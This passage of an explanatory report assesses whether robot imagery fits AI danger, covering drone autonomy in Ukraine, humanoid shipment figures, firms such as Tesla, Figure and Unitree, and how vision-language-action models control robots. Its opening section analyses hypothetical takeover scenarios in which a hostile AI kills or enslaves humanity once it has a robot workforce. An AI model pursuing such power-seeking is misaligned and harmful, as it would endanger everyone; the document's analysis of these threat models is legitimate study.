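It is unclear how long a robot workforce would take to build. Turchin suggests about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, but gives no calculation. *One does not simply replace the humans* argues that mass-producing robots takes a great deal of human infrastructure, from mining to chip manufacture to final assembly, so an AI would probably do better to keep people around. The paper agrees with Turchin that an AI would depend on people, but suggests the dependence would last much longer than he thinks.

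Turchin may also overestimate how much an AI would have to build. He says the robotic infrastructure must grow to a size comparable to the world economy, but much of that economy feeds, houses and entertains people. An AI on its own could do without those industries, although it would still need power, chips and spare parts, and modern chips depend on a very long chain of suppliers.

A more basic objection is that an AI might not care whether it survives. The research group AI Impacts points out that some humans commit murder-suicide, and that an AI without long-term goals might have no reason to protect its own future. Such an AI could kill everyone before a single robot was ready to take over a power station. AI Impacts adds that it would also have less reason to kill everyone, because long-term goals make it useful to seize as many resources as possible. This makes the scenario less likely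 but doesn't rule it out. An AI that did want to survive might also misjudge how long it could last without people.

Turchin's argument therefore implies that an AI would need robots, or something that can do their work, to carry on after people die out. It wouldn't need them to take over, because Turchin says it could rule by enslaving people instead. How much his argument supports the robot image depends partly on how someone compares the two outcomes. A person who thinks permanent rule by a hostile AI would be nearly as bad as extinction has much less reason to watch the robots.

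## The case that machines matter but the human shape misleads

A third position is that machines belong in a picture of dangerous AI, but the usual picture shows the wrong ones. People who hold this view agree that dangerous AI has a body that can do violence, but they reject the human shape and think a drone would make a better picture.

A robot's size, shape and layout largely determine what it can do, as Stanford (2026) points out in a review of robotics. A drone can fly over a wall but can't repair a generator. A viewer who expects an armed android will therefore misjudge how the danger arrives and what would stop it.

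### Which robots factories make

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated robot production in 2025 for five form factors. They wrote the study for Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI.

| Form factor | Made in 2025 | Number per humanoid | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 1 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 5 | 10 months |
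| Robot arms | 570,000 | 36 | about 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 1,000 | about 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 2,100 | about 3.5 years |

Factories thus made about a thousand drones for every humanoid. Inside Logistics' *Humanoid robot production surges in 2025 but real-world deployment remains limited* cites a higher count of humanoids, over 20,000, from the research firm Interact Analysis, which would lower the ratio to about 800 to one. On either count, humanoids were less than a tenth of one per cent of the robots made that year.

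These figures show how common each type of robot is, not how dangerous it is. Robot vacuum cleaners pose little danger, yet they make up most of the 33 million wheeled robots. The harm a type of robot does depends on how many are in use, how much time they spend near people, and how likely each one is to hurt someone in that time. Humanoids would do as much total harm as drones if the average humanoid did a thousand times as much harm in a year as the average drone.

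The drone figure also counts photography drones together with drones that carry warheads. But the war in Ukraine has pushed production of first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, to over two million a year. That is still more than a hundred times the number of humanoids. Yearly production overstates how many drones exist at any one time, though, because an attack drone usually destroys itself on its first successful mission, while a robot arm can work for years.

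Another problem is that many robots contain little or no AI. Epoch AI notes in a separate report on robot abilities that the large majority of industrial robots follow scripts or have a person controlling them. A welding arm that repeats one movement all day can crush a hand, but a reader would learn nothing about AI from a photograph of it. Supporting the third position therefore requires evidence about what AI does in robots, and most of that evidence comes from the war in Ukraine.

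### How far drones choose their own targets

Drones cause 70–80% of casualties on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to Shekhovtsov in *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*. The Vietnamese outlet VTC News reported in January 2026, in *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, that drones under full human control were still numerous and still caused most of the casualties, so most of this harm is not done by AI. A photograph of such a drone above an article on AI would be misleading in the same way as a photograph of an android, because a person at a screen makes the drone's decisions.

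Jamming gives both armies a reason to hand over some of those decisions. A drone that depends on a radio link is useless once the enemy blocks the link, which often happens just before impact. VTC News describes a Ukrainian attack on a warehouse near the Russian border in which two pilots lost ordinary drones to jamming. A third crew then flew a semi-autonomous drone called Bumblebee within sight of the building, checked the camera picture against a digital map, confirmed the target and flipped a switch. The drone dived and lost contact near the ground, but its software kept the warehouse in view and steered it into the wall. Bumblebees had made over 1,000 combat flights by the spring of 2025, according to the manufacturer's documents.

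Soldiers call this function "target lock", and many Ukrainian drones now have it. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, relaying an August 2026 Business Insider report, quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment. He says a human remains largely in control in every system now deployed on the battlefield. The person picks the target, and the machine only finishes the attack.

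A Russian drone appears to have gone further on 6 July 2026, when it killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into how it worked. An operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and it used stored pictures of the terrain to stay on course. As it approached, it chose the exact target itself, probably propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise.

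The evidence that the drones chose their own targets is good but incomplete. They had no antennas for contact with an operator, but Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone can also follow a route programmed in advance. The code is stronger evidence. Ukrainian experts read it from an unencrypted onboard computer and say it shows which objects the system would attack. But those experts belong to one side in the war, and the wreckage that reporters examined came from two other drones. Nvidia confirmed only that the computer in the photographs was one of its products.

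Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* adds that the drone never reached its target, because it failed to get round a building next to the petrol station and exploded there. If the investigators are right, the software chose a gas tank as its target, and the drone exploded before reaching it, killing three people nearby. This could happen without the AI being hostile to humans.

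Whether the drone was "fully autonomous" depends on the definition. Meduza uses the phrase for a machine that picks the tank after a person has picked the petrol station. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes a similar process, in which an operator guides the drone to an area and the drone then searches for the target alone. But he says this is one reason operators will still be needed, and that it is too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons.

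Ukraine is also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to a former defence minister cited by Meduza, though no deaths have been reported from those tests. Ukraine says some drones in *Operation Spiderweb*, the June 2025 attack on Russian airbases, continued along a planned route after losing their signal, and their warheads armed themselves when they detected targets. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives will remove humans from targeting entirely.

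The drone in Zaporizhzhia looked like a toy plane, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*. Yet the city's air-defence commander, Colonel Serhii Minaiev, said that in a few years people would be living in a *Terminator* film. He explained that machines were making the decisions to strike. His comparison was about who decides, but many listeners will picture a metal skeleton rather than a small aircraft.

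A photograph of the drone would correct the shape but show little of the danger. A drone that a person flies and one that picks its own targets differ in their software, and from the ground they can look almost identical, apart from an antenna that few people would notice.

There is much less public evidence of armed robot dogs attacking people under AI control than there is for drones. Thubron, in *A Trump-linked startup is sending humanoid robots to the Ukraine battlefield*, lists robot dogs among the technologies that the war has brought into combat for the first time. Denain and Rivière attribute the growth in robot dog production to inspection, security and surveillance, which don't require a gun. A robot dog can still help to kill by finding people for other weapons to attack, and the one in Barez's trial picked out crowds.

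### Humanoids for armed forces

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco startup founded in 2024, is trying to build the kind of robot shown in popular images of AI danger. It makes a humanoid called Phantom for industrial and military work. The company has announced far more than it has tested.

Mike LeBlanc, a former US marine and co-founder of the company that makes the Phantom robots, wants a robot that can use any weapon a person can, according to bzh.life's *В Україну відправили двох гуманоїдних роботів Phantom*, which relays an article in TIME. Népszava's *Terminátor helyett Phantom* (2026), which relays Euronews, says that Phantoms could use weapons from 2027. Politis' *Η Ουκρανία δοκιμάζει στο πεδίο της μάχης τα πρώτα ανθρωποειδή ρομπότ* reports that the company also planned to build up to 50,000 robots by the end of 2027. Denain and Rivière's estimate of world production in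 2025 is less than a third of that.

Foundation also has research contracts worth $24 million with the US Army, Navy and Air Force. Thubron says these pay for feasibility tests in inspection, logistics and weapons handling. A feasibility contract shows that an armed force wants to know whether a machine could be useful, not that it intends to buy one.

The trial was much more modest. In February 2026, Foundation sent two Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) describes the work as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. The tests showed that the robots needed stronger joints, longer battery life and the ability to get up after a fall. They could carry only about 20 kilograms and were not waterproof, according to Thubron, though Foundation's chief executive said they had shown they could pick up supplies.

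Other robots already do that job. Politis cites a Ukrainian state outlet's count of thousands of robot missions in January 2026, mostly to carry ammunition and other supplies to the front. A humanoid would have to do the work better than those machines, and two prototypes that struggled with rain and falls don't yet suggest that it would.

Foundation has since announced a second model, which it says can carry 91 kilograms and withstand rain and dust. It had planned the model for April 2026, but InternetUA reported in November that early production would not begin until early 2027. The company had also run short of cash and paid its staff late. InternetUA says that Foundation does not rule out armed versions if the US military asks for them, but that its defence work currently focuses on logistics.

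Foundation promises that a person will make the final decision to use force. If it keeps that promise, an armed Phantom would look far more like the robot image than the Russian drone does, but would have less autonomy in selecting targets.

Evidence on Chinese military humanoids is weaker still. Thubron mentions that China has released reports on the robots' potential for war, which shows interest but isn't evidence of a trial. The table separates developers' announcements from what armies have done.

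| Machine | Announced | Tested | Used in attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that pursues a target a person chose | Yes | Yes | Yes, regularly |
| Drone that chooses its final target | Yes | Yes, by Russia and Ukraine | Yes, if the findings on Zaporizhzhia are correct |
| Phantom humanoid | Yes, with armed versions possible | Yes, in supply and reconnaissance | No reported case |

Some headlines blur these distinctions. Népszava's headline translates as "Phantom instead of Terminator", although the picture caption says the robot mainly carries loads for now. A reader could think that robot soldiers had reached the front, when in fact two load-carrying robots had been sent there for a test.

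### Why firms choose the human shape

If a drone makes a better weapon, firms need some other reason to build machines with arms and legs. The usual engineering argument is that people have designed buildings, vehicles and tools around their own bodies, so a robot with roughly human reach can use ordinary door handles and drills. LeBlanc applies this to war, arguing that a humanoid could enter bunkers that drones can't reach and fire existing rifles, so an army would not have to develop special weapons for it. Foundation also suggests that a robot with a human-like heat signature might confuse the enemy, which is one of the few military uses where looking like a person is the advantage.

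Training is another reason to give robots a human shape. Foundation says its control system learns physical tasks by watching people and may need only 60 demonstrations of an operation. A robot with two arms and hands can copy the person's movements fairly directly. Engineers would have to translate those movements for a machine with one arm and a suction cup, and some would have no equivalent.

The human shape also has heavy costs:

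- **Balance.** Digi24's *Ucraina testează un robot care să fie trimis pe front* reports that humanoids often lose their balance. It quotes Prahlad Vadakkepat, a robotics researcher in Singapore, who asks whether a humanoid could fall beside a baby without hurting it, as a person can.
- **Complexity.** About 20 motors move a Phantom, and a minor fault can disable one of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that a typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at a joint. Tesla's current humanoid has roughly 50 actuators, the parts that produce movement, in each hand.
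- **Energy.** Wheels are roughly ten times as efficient as legs, according to the website Live in the Future. The exact figure must depend on the ground, and stairs reverse the advantage, but a factory floor is flat.

Firms drop parts of the human shape when the drawbacks become too great. Live in the Future reports that Sanctuary AI, a robot maker, moved its Phoenix robot onto a wheeled base, and says that a robot on wheels is no longer a humanoid. Under a looser definition Phoenix still qualifies, because it has a torso and two arms, so the example is stronger evidence against legs than against the whole human layout. Robots may not always need human-like hands either. Denain and Rivière note that Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, has achieved high-precision tasks with simple grippers.

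Some robots may be given a human shape for its appearance rather than for engineering reasons. Denain and Rivière say that most buyers of today's humanoids want them for research or marketing, because the robots can do little useful work. A company that buys a robot to attract attention at a trade fair has good reason to prefer one that looks like a film robot. Live in the Future goes further and claims that the human form is the product being sold, even where it limits performance.

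Fiction could have influenced the design through these buyers, even if no engineer set out to copy a film. The Royal Society's remark about stories inspiring people in the field suggests that fiction could also have influenced founders directly, but there is little firm evidence of that for today's humanoids. Tesla's robot shares the name Optimus with the hero of the *Transformers* films, but this only shows what name the company thought customers would recognise, not why it gave the robot legs.

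One way to separate the explanations is to look at which robots customers buy when they are paying for work instead of attention. If they keep buying two-legged robots for flat floors where wheels would be cheaper, engineering can't be the whole reason for the legs. The engineering explanation gains support if legs disappear from factories but remain in homes with stairs. Sanctuary AI's change of base is a single example of this pattern.

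If fiction influenced the design of real humanoid robots, it is part of the reason they resemble fictional ones. The growing number of humanoids would then reflect the popularity of a familiar shape as well as its usefulness, and would be even weaker evidence of where AI is dangerous.

### Weapons and workers

Defenders of the human shape can accept all the evidence about drones and still argue that a weapon and a worker need different bodies. An attack drone only has to reach a target and explode, while a household or factory robot has to do many jobs, day after day, in places designed for people.

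A rough calculation shows why this favours a general machine. Foundation estimates that a Phantom could cost less than $20,000 if it built 500,000 of them. Suppose that a humanoid costs $20,000 and a specialised robot for one household chore costs $1,000. The break-even point is then twenty chores. A household with ten chores would do better to buy ten specialised robots. With fifty chores, the humanoid would cost less than half as much, provided it could do all of them well, even if it were not the best machine for any single one.

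This reply has limits, because much of the saving comes from having two arms and a wide range of skills, which a machine on wheels could also have. Factories can also change the workplace to suit the robot, as they have done for decades with robot arms. Denain and Rivière acknowledge that future work may fall to coordinated fleets of different robots, or to robots with shapes that don't yet exist in large numbers. The human shape therefore looks most useful in old buildings with stairs and varied work, and less useful in a new factory.

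The reply also changes which danger the human shape illustrates. A humanoid could reasonably illustrate Turchin's worry about a robot workforce, but it should not be shown with a gun, because that would put a worker's body in a job that drones already do. Even an unarmed humanoid would be the wrong machine to show with an article about AI in current wars.

The rarity of humanoids is a less durable objection to the robot image than the fact that drones are used as weapons and humanoids as workers. If 2022–2025 trends simply continued, according to Denain and Rivière, factories would make about 75 million humanoids and 312 million drones in 2031, and the ratio of drones to humanoids would fall from a thousand to about four. They consider the humanoid figure much more speculative than the others because it extends a trend that began from very few machines. But even if it proved correct, an army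 would still have little reason to use a walking robot instead of a drone to strike a target such as a petrol station.

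## How many humanoid robots exist, and what they do

Manufacturers probably shipped between 50,000 and 60,000 humanoid robots from the start of 2024 to the end of September 2026. The research firm Counterpoint counted about 16,000 in 2025 and, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026), over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026. IDC, another research firm, put 2025 shipments at around 18,000, up 508% from the previous year (CGTN, 2026), which implies about 3,000 in 2024. Some of these robots will have broken or gone into storage, so the number in use is smaller.

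### Why the counts disagree

Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 robots to more than 40,000. The lowest is from the Californian firm Smart Analytics Global, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives over 22,000. IDC estimated nearly 25,000, according to IT之家's *IDC：今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近 2.5 万台同比增长 432.1%* (2026). The consultancy Frost & Sullivan estimated 36,000, according to 世界新聞網's *中國人形機器人上半年出貨逾1.9萬台 占全球78%* (2026).

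Two Chinese industry bodies published high figures for China alone. The Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance claims that Chinese makers shipped over 30,000 humanoid robots, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid robot shipments surge in China* (2026). A committee that presented its report at a robot conference in Beijing put the number at more than 40,000, according to Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

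Three of the research firms also give figures for the two largest makers, AgiBot of Shanghai and Unitree of Hangzhou. Yeniçağ's *Robotlar iş gücünü sarmaya hazırlanıyor. Yüzde 432 arttı* (2026) reports IDC's figures.

| Shipped, January–June 2026 | Smart Analytics Global | Counterpoint | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | 8,400 | 9,700 | 8,600 |
| Unitree | 5,900 | over 7,000 | 5,000 |
| All other makers, by subtraction | 4,800 | about 5,500 | about 11,000 |
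| World total | 19,100 | over 22,000 | nearly 25,000 |

IDC has the highest total of the three but the lowest figure for Unitree. Its total is higher because it found about twice as many robots from smaller makers. Those robots are hard to check. The other eight makers that Yeniçağ lists shipped fewer than 4,000 between them, which leaves over 7,000 unaccounted for. The newspaper probably left some companies out. The last maker on its list, the American company Figure, shipped only "dozens", so if the list were a true top ten, the rest would have had to come from more than 70 makers that each shipped even fewer. That is possible, since China has over 140 humanoid makers.

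The firms may disagree partly because they define humanoids differently. Frost & Sullivan may have counted many small, cheap robots that IDC left out. It estimated revenue of $540 million from 36,000 robots, or $15,000 each, whereas IDC's figures come to about $30,000 each. Wheels are unlikely to explain the gap between IDC and Counterpoint, because an IDC analysis described by IT Brief UK includes humanoids on wheels, and Counterpoint includes Galbot, which makes a two-armed robot on wheels.

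The firms also have trouble counting a single company's robots. For 2025, the research firm Omdia credited Unitree with 4,200 humanoids, according to TechNode's *China's AgiBot leads global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, Omdia says* (2026). IDC credited AgiBot with about 5,200 and ranked Unitree second. On the day IDC published its ranking, Unitree announced that it had shipped over 5,500. Both companies want to be the world's largest, so their own figures also warrant some caution.

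The three research firms agree much better on the trend, with growth of between 270% and 430% in a year. The industry bodies' figures could be right under a broad enough definition, but both bodies have an interest in a large Chinese industry. The safer estimate for the half-year is 19,000 to 25,000 robots.

Chinese companies made between 95% and 97% of these robots, according to IDC and Smart Analytics Global. Customers in China bought 78% of them, by IDC's count, and buyers everywhere else took about 5,500 in six months. In the United States, a July 2026 rule blocks approval of new foreign-made models, although makers can keep selling those already approved. IDC doesn't expect American makers to reach large-scale production until the end of 2028 (*What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?*, 2026). An American newspaper reader is therefore far more likely to see a humanoid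 in a picture than in person.

### What buyers do with them

According to Counterpoint, over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went into entertainment, research or collecting training data for robots. Reception, guiding and other services took about 19%, manufacturing 13% and warehouses 5%. IDC, which uses slightly different categories, similarly found that research and education, performances and government data-collection centres took 69%, down from 83.8% in 2025.

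Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict both firms. Its founder, Linda Sui, said industrial and commercial applications made up more than 70% of shipments. Much of the difference may come from how each firm defines "commercial". Counterpoint notes that AgiBot's X2 robots are popular in China's rental market for performances. One firm could count a robot rented to dance in a shopping centre as entertainment, while another could count it as commercial.

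The number of humanoids doing paid productive work depends on what counts as productive. Manufacturing and warehouses together took 18%, or about 4,000 robots in half a year. At most that many were doing industrial work, because many of them were on trial. IDC wrote that industrial humanoids in 2025 were mostly on demonstration lines or in proof-of-concept tests. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi still described factory and warehouse use as proof of concept in December 2026, and expected clearer growth in the first half of 2027.

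Adding all the service robots would double the share to 37%, but their jobs vary widely. AgiBot's fleet at the Chimelong theme parks in China should reach about 1,000 robots by the end of 2026, according to IT之家. Galbot's pharmacy robots, a joint project with the delivery company Meituan, have moved from trials to daily operation. A robot that fetches medicines does a shop assistant's work, while one that greets theme park visitors may be doing a new job, and its owner may lose little if it breaks down.

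Homes are a very small market so far. IDC reports that makers have begun selling small, low-cost humanoids to Chinese consumers, mainly for children's education and companionship. Housework is much harder, and companies are still testing humanoids that can do it.

### Tesla

Elon Musk announced a Tesla humanoid in August 2021, with a dancer in a bodysuit standing in for the robot, and said a prototype would probably be ready the next year. Tesla showed one in 2022, but it has been less successful at meeting its production targets. In March 2025 Musk told employees that he hoped to build about 5,000 of the robots, called Optimus, that year. Counterpoint estimated that Tesla made nearly 5% of the humanoids installed in 2025 (Robotics and Automation News, 2026), which is fewer than 800. Omdia's estimate was a few hundred at most (Fortune, 2026).

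Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Tesla was still installing its new robot production line, when investors had hoped to hear how many robots it had built there. On 21 October Tesla announced that production had begun in Fremont, California, where it used to build two of its older car models. Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) quotes Tesla's claim that these are its first production-quality robots. Tesla published neither a price nor the number built. It had still given no figure hours before its annual meeting on 3 December, according to *Tesla Aktie* (2026).

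Tesla's Fremont line is meant to produce a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. One week at that rate would nearly match the world's entire output for the first half of 2026. *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) reports that Musk said reaching that rate would take at least a year, and that Tesla has about 10,000 components and production details to sort out.

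Tesla's first production robots aren't for sale. Infobae reports that they go to an internal programme called Optimus Academy, where they collect training data before Tesla gives them productive tasks in its own factories. Production therefore increases the number of humanoids but doesn't yet add much to the work they do. Musk expects to deliver robots to other companies around the end of 2027.

Musk's comments on Optimus's weaknesses are more informative than his targets, because he has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses. He said that the hands were still hard to design and that Tesla had to improve some components to make the robot safe, reliable and durable, according to iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* (2026). He also acknowledged that Optimus wasn't ready for open-ended tasks, meaning those that don't follow a fixed sequence. At the annual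 meeting he said that manufacturing at scale was much harder than building prototypes, and that he expected Tesla to be making a useful robot at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Tesla Explores Possible SpaceX Combination as Cybercab Takes Center Stage* (2026).

### Figure

Figure has one of the best-documented records of factory work. Until late 2025, its Figure 02 robots lifted sheet-metal parts at a BMW plant in daily ten-hour shifts. The company's recent videos show a later model, the Figure 03. Figure reports that the Figure 02s ran for over 1,250 hours, moved more than 90,000 parts and contributed to the production of over 30,000 cars. Interesting Engineering repeats these totals, and BMW has not disputed them.

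These totals work out to three parts per car and one part about every 50 seconds, which is a real but narrow production job. The hours for the whole deployment equal about 31 forty-hour weeks, less than a year's work for one full-time employee.

The totals don't include the number of times a person had to intervene, which matters as much as the hours. A robot that needed help every ten minutes could have moved the same 90,000 parts as one that needed it once a week, but it would have saved BMW little labour and would be weak evidence that an AI system could run a factory without people.

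Figure's output is also unclear. The company claims to have built at least 1,000 robots, while IDC counts only dozens shipped in the first half of 2026. Both can be right, because robots that Figure builds and keeps for its own tests count as production but not as shipments. The two counts may also cover different periods.

Figure's recruitment fits this explanation. In November 2026 it advertised for a coordinator in Santa Clara, California, to supervise humanoids and their human operators overnight. *Figure AI offers up to $45 an hour to oversee humanoid robots* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the coordinator would deal with malfunctions and sometimes control the robots directly. But *AI startup hiring humans to oversee robots during overnight shifts* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that the advertisement also mentions keeping robots running for "real commercial use cases", so some of them may be working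 for customers from Figure's own premises. The advertisement shows that Figure still needs people close to its robots, but not how often those people take control.

### Unitree

Unitree sells thousands of humanoids at a profit, mostly to customers who don't need them for factory work. It launched its main model, the G1, in 2024 at a starting price of $16,000, and a smaller one, the R1, in 2025 at $5,900. In 2025 humanoids brought in over 51% of the company's revenue, more than its robot dogs for the first time, according to an analysis of its stock-market prospectus in I-Connect007's *China's Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026).

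Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) puts Unitree's total 2025 revenue at nearly 1.7 billion yuan. If half of that came from 5,500 humanoids, the average price was nearly 160,000 yuan, or a little over $20,000. This is above the G1's starting price, perhaps because universities and laboratories often pay extra for versions they can program.

The company has since listed its shares in Shanghai. In the first nine months of 2026 it had revenue of 1.8 billion yuan and a net profit of 387 million, according to Global Times (2026). Counterpoint says the company's typical customers buy small batches for research and entertainment, and that it sells less to service businesses than its competitors do.

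Unitree's profits are therefore good evidence of demand for humanoids but weak evidence of what the robots can do. A university can learn a lot from a robot that falls over, and an event organiser needs one to dance well for only a few minutes, but a factory replacing a worker with the same robot would need it to work all day.

### Who or what controls the robot

A person can steer a humanoid from a distance, which engineers call teleoperation. The robot can also repeat a rehearsed routine, or an AI model can choose its movements based on camera images. Viewers of a short video often can't tell which method is being used, and companies don't always say.

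At a Tesla event in October 2024, Optimus robots served drinks and talked to guests. Dir.bg's *Figure отговори на критиките на Мъск с 41-секунден тест на хуманоиден робот* (2026) reports that remote operators controlled some of the robots' actions, which Tesla didn't mention during the presentation. In December 2025 an Optimus fell over backwards at a demonstration in Miami. The way it moved its hands as it fell started an argument about whether someone was controlling it remotely, but the fall doesn't prove it either way.

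Elon Musk said in November 2026 that many humanoid demonstrations were staged and relied on pre-programmed movements. He suggested testing a robot by asking it to pick up an apple and then moving the table. Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, replied with a 41-second video of a Figure 03 finding the apple after someone moved the table. He called it fully autonomous and "zero shot", meaning that Figure hadn't trained the robot for that scene. The robot could still have practised picking up apples elsewhere. Playtech's *Un robot umanoid de la Figure AI răspunde provocării lui Elon Musk* (2026) points out that one company video isn't independent verification.

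Longer tests are more informative. In May 2026 Figure broadcast eight continuous hours of parcel sorting live. It also tested its robots in 30 homes they had never visited, on jobs such as making beds, folding towels and putting away toys. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%. These are Figure's own results, but the 183 reported failures make them easier to believe than a demonstration of a single success. If each attempt had the same chance of success and didn't affect the others, a robot would complete three chores in a row about 18% of the time.

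The table gives the usual control method for each use. It is only a rough guide, because one robot can switch between methods and companies rarely publish how often this happens.

| Use | Examples | Usual form of control |
|---|---|---|
| Research and data collection | University laboratories, Chinese data centres, Optimus Academy | Mixed; people often steer the robot to produce training data |
| Entertainment | Dancing at events, rented performers | Mostly rehearsed, though the robot balances by itself |
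| Reception and service | Theme-park guides, pharmacy robots | Mixed, with little public detail |
| Factory work | Figure 02 at BMW, AgiBot robots loading machines | Autonomous in a narrow task, by the makers' accounts, with people on hand |
| Homes | Figure's test homes, small companions for children | Autonomous in Figure's tests, with many failures; little public detail about the companions |

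Some Chinese makers say their humanoids can do less predictable jobs autonomously. X-Humanoid told Global Times that its robots can read work orders and inspect electrical cabinets by themselves, and that electricity companies already use them in several provinces. At a conference, another developer showed a humanoid closing a gas valve and pointing a fire extinguisher without a remote control, though it did this on a prepared exhibition stand, which is much easier than working in a burning building.

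### What this means for the robot image

Humanoid robots support claim 1 of the robot image, that dangerous AI comes in a body, less than the shipment figures suggest. A humanoid under full remote control isn't embodied AI, and one performing a rehearsed dance needs AI for little more than balance. The best examples are robots whose movements an AI model determines as they work. Counterpoint's figures are consistent with perhaps a few thousand of these in factories and warehouses, and the number in shops and laboratories is unknown. They are still a real change since 2021, when Tesla had to use a human dancer in place of a robot.

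Teleoperation also makes photographs harder to interpret. A genuine picture of Optimus serving drinks in 2024 might fail Dihal and Duarte's honesty criterion, because remote operators were doing some of the work.

The new robots have done more to support Claim 2, that the body is human-shaped, though it had very little support before. Counterpoint expects shipments of over 50,000 humanoids in 2026, and Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000. Even if drone production had stayed at its 2025 level, factories would be making roughly 300 drones for every humanoid in 2026, compared with a thousand in 2025.

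Many of the new humanoids are also smaller than the ones in films. IDC counts 5,200 humanoids shipped by AgiBot in 2025, of which only 1,300 were full-size. Counterpoint says demand for small humanoids is strong in research and entertainment, the largest uses. A child-sized robot dancing in a theme park fits claim 2, but it looks little like the Terminator and would be much weaker in a fight.

Tesla's plans would change these proportions if it carried them out. Building a million Optimus robots a year would lower the ratio to about 16 drones per humanoid at 2025 levels of drone production, and Tesla intends the robots to do much more than perform. But by early December 2026, it had not published how many it had built.

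## How AI models control robots, and how well they generalise

A humanoid needs little AI to repeat a rehearsed dance, but a growing number of robots run on models closely related to those behind chatbots. Engineers take a neural network that has already learned from text and pictures, and train it further to turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. The result is called a *vision-language-action model*. It is a common type of *robot foundation model*, a single large model for controlling robots across many tasks and sometimes many bodies.

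Whether these models make the robot image more accurate depends on how well they *generalise*, meaning how often they succeed in rooms, with objects or on tasks that were not in their training. A robot that works only at the station where its maker trained it is not very different from an ordinary factory arm, while one that could do unfamiliar jobs in unfamiliar buildings would be much closer to the robots in films.

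### From chatbot to robot controller

Google took the main step in using language models to control robots in July 2023, with a model called RT-2, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. The company already had PaLM-E, a language model that could interpret pictures and write commands such as "move the blue block to the left", which a second, smaller model turned into movements. The RT-2 team dropped the smaller model and trained PaLM-E to write the movements itself, as a row of numbers for the position, rotation and opening of the robot's gripper. After each row, the robot moved its arm a few inches, its camera took a new picture, and the model wrote the next row.

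In one test of RT-2, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter with photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she was not in the robot data. The network had learned what she looked like from the internet and could connect that knowledge to a movement. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2 and now runs the startup Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that this was when the approach "clicked". He also called the demonstration "totally unimpressive", because the robot was so clumsy. Even the smallest version of RT-2 produced only about five actions a second, and smooth movement takes about 50.

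Newer robot models still start from general-purpose ones. Physical Intelligence built its π0.7 model, released in April 2026, on Gemma 3, a Google model that answers questions about text and pictures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a robot model based on the same family.

### One instruction, step by step

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes its model in enough detail to trace how it processes an instruction to a two-armed robot, such as "put the cup in the sink".

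1. A planning model turns the instruction into a smaller one, such as "pick up the cup". A person can also supply these subtasks.
2. The robot sends the network up to four camera images: one from the front, one from each wrist and sometimes one from behind. It adds up to six earlier frames, taken a second apart, and the current position of every joint.
3. An image generator can add a picture of the near future, such as the gripper closed around the cup's handle. This helps because the words "pick up the cup" leave open where to hold it.
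4. A network with four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, processes the pictures and words together. This is the part that began as Gemma 3.
5. A smaller network, the "action expert", uses the result to produce 50 future positions for the joints or the gripper. It starts from random values and refines all 50 together in five rounds, a technique called flow matching.
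6. A simple motor controller compares each joint's actual position with the target and drives the motor to close the gap.
7. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 positions, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds on most of the company's robots. It then switches to a new set based on fresh images.

The cycle repeats until the gripper holds the cup. The planner then moves on to the next subtasks, which are carrying the cup to the sink and letting go of it.

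Because the robot keeps taking new pictures, it can adjust if someone moves the cup, while a robot following a fixed script would close its gripper on empty air. The adjustment isn't instant, because the robot may act on old images for up to half a second. Computing also takes time, so Ai and colleagues trained the model with artificial delays of up to 240 milliseconds to keep the movements smooth.

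### Slow planners and fast controllers

Large networks encode more knowledge about the world than small ones but take longer to run, and a humanoid that waited for a large network each time it corrected its balance would fall over. Developers therefore divide the work between layers that run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three such layers in the model that controls the company's humanoids.

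| Layer | Its part in moving the cup | Typical rate |
|---|---|---|
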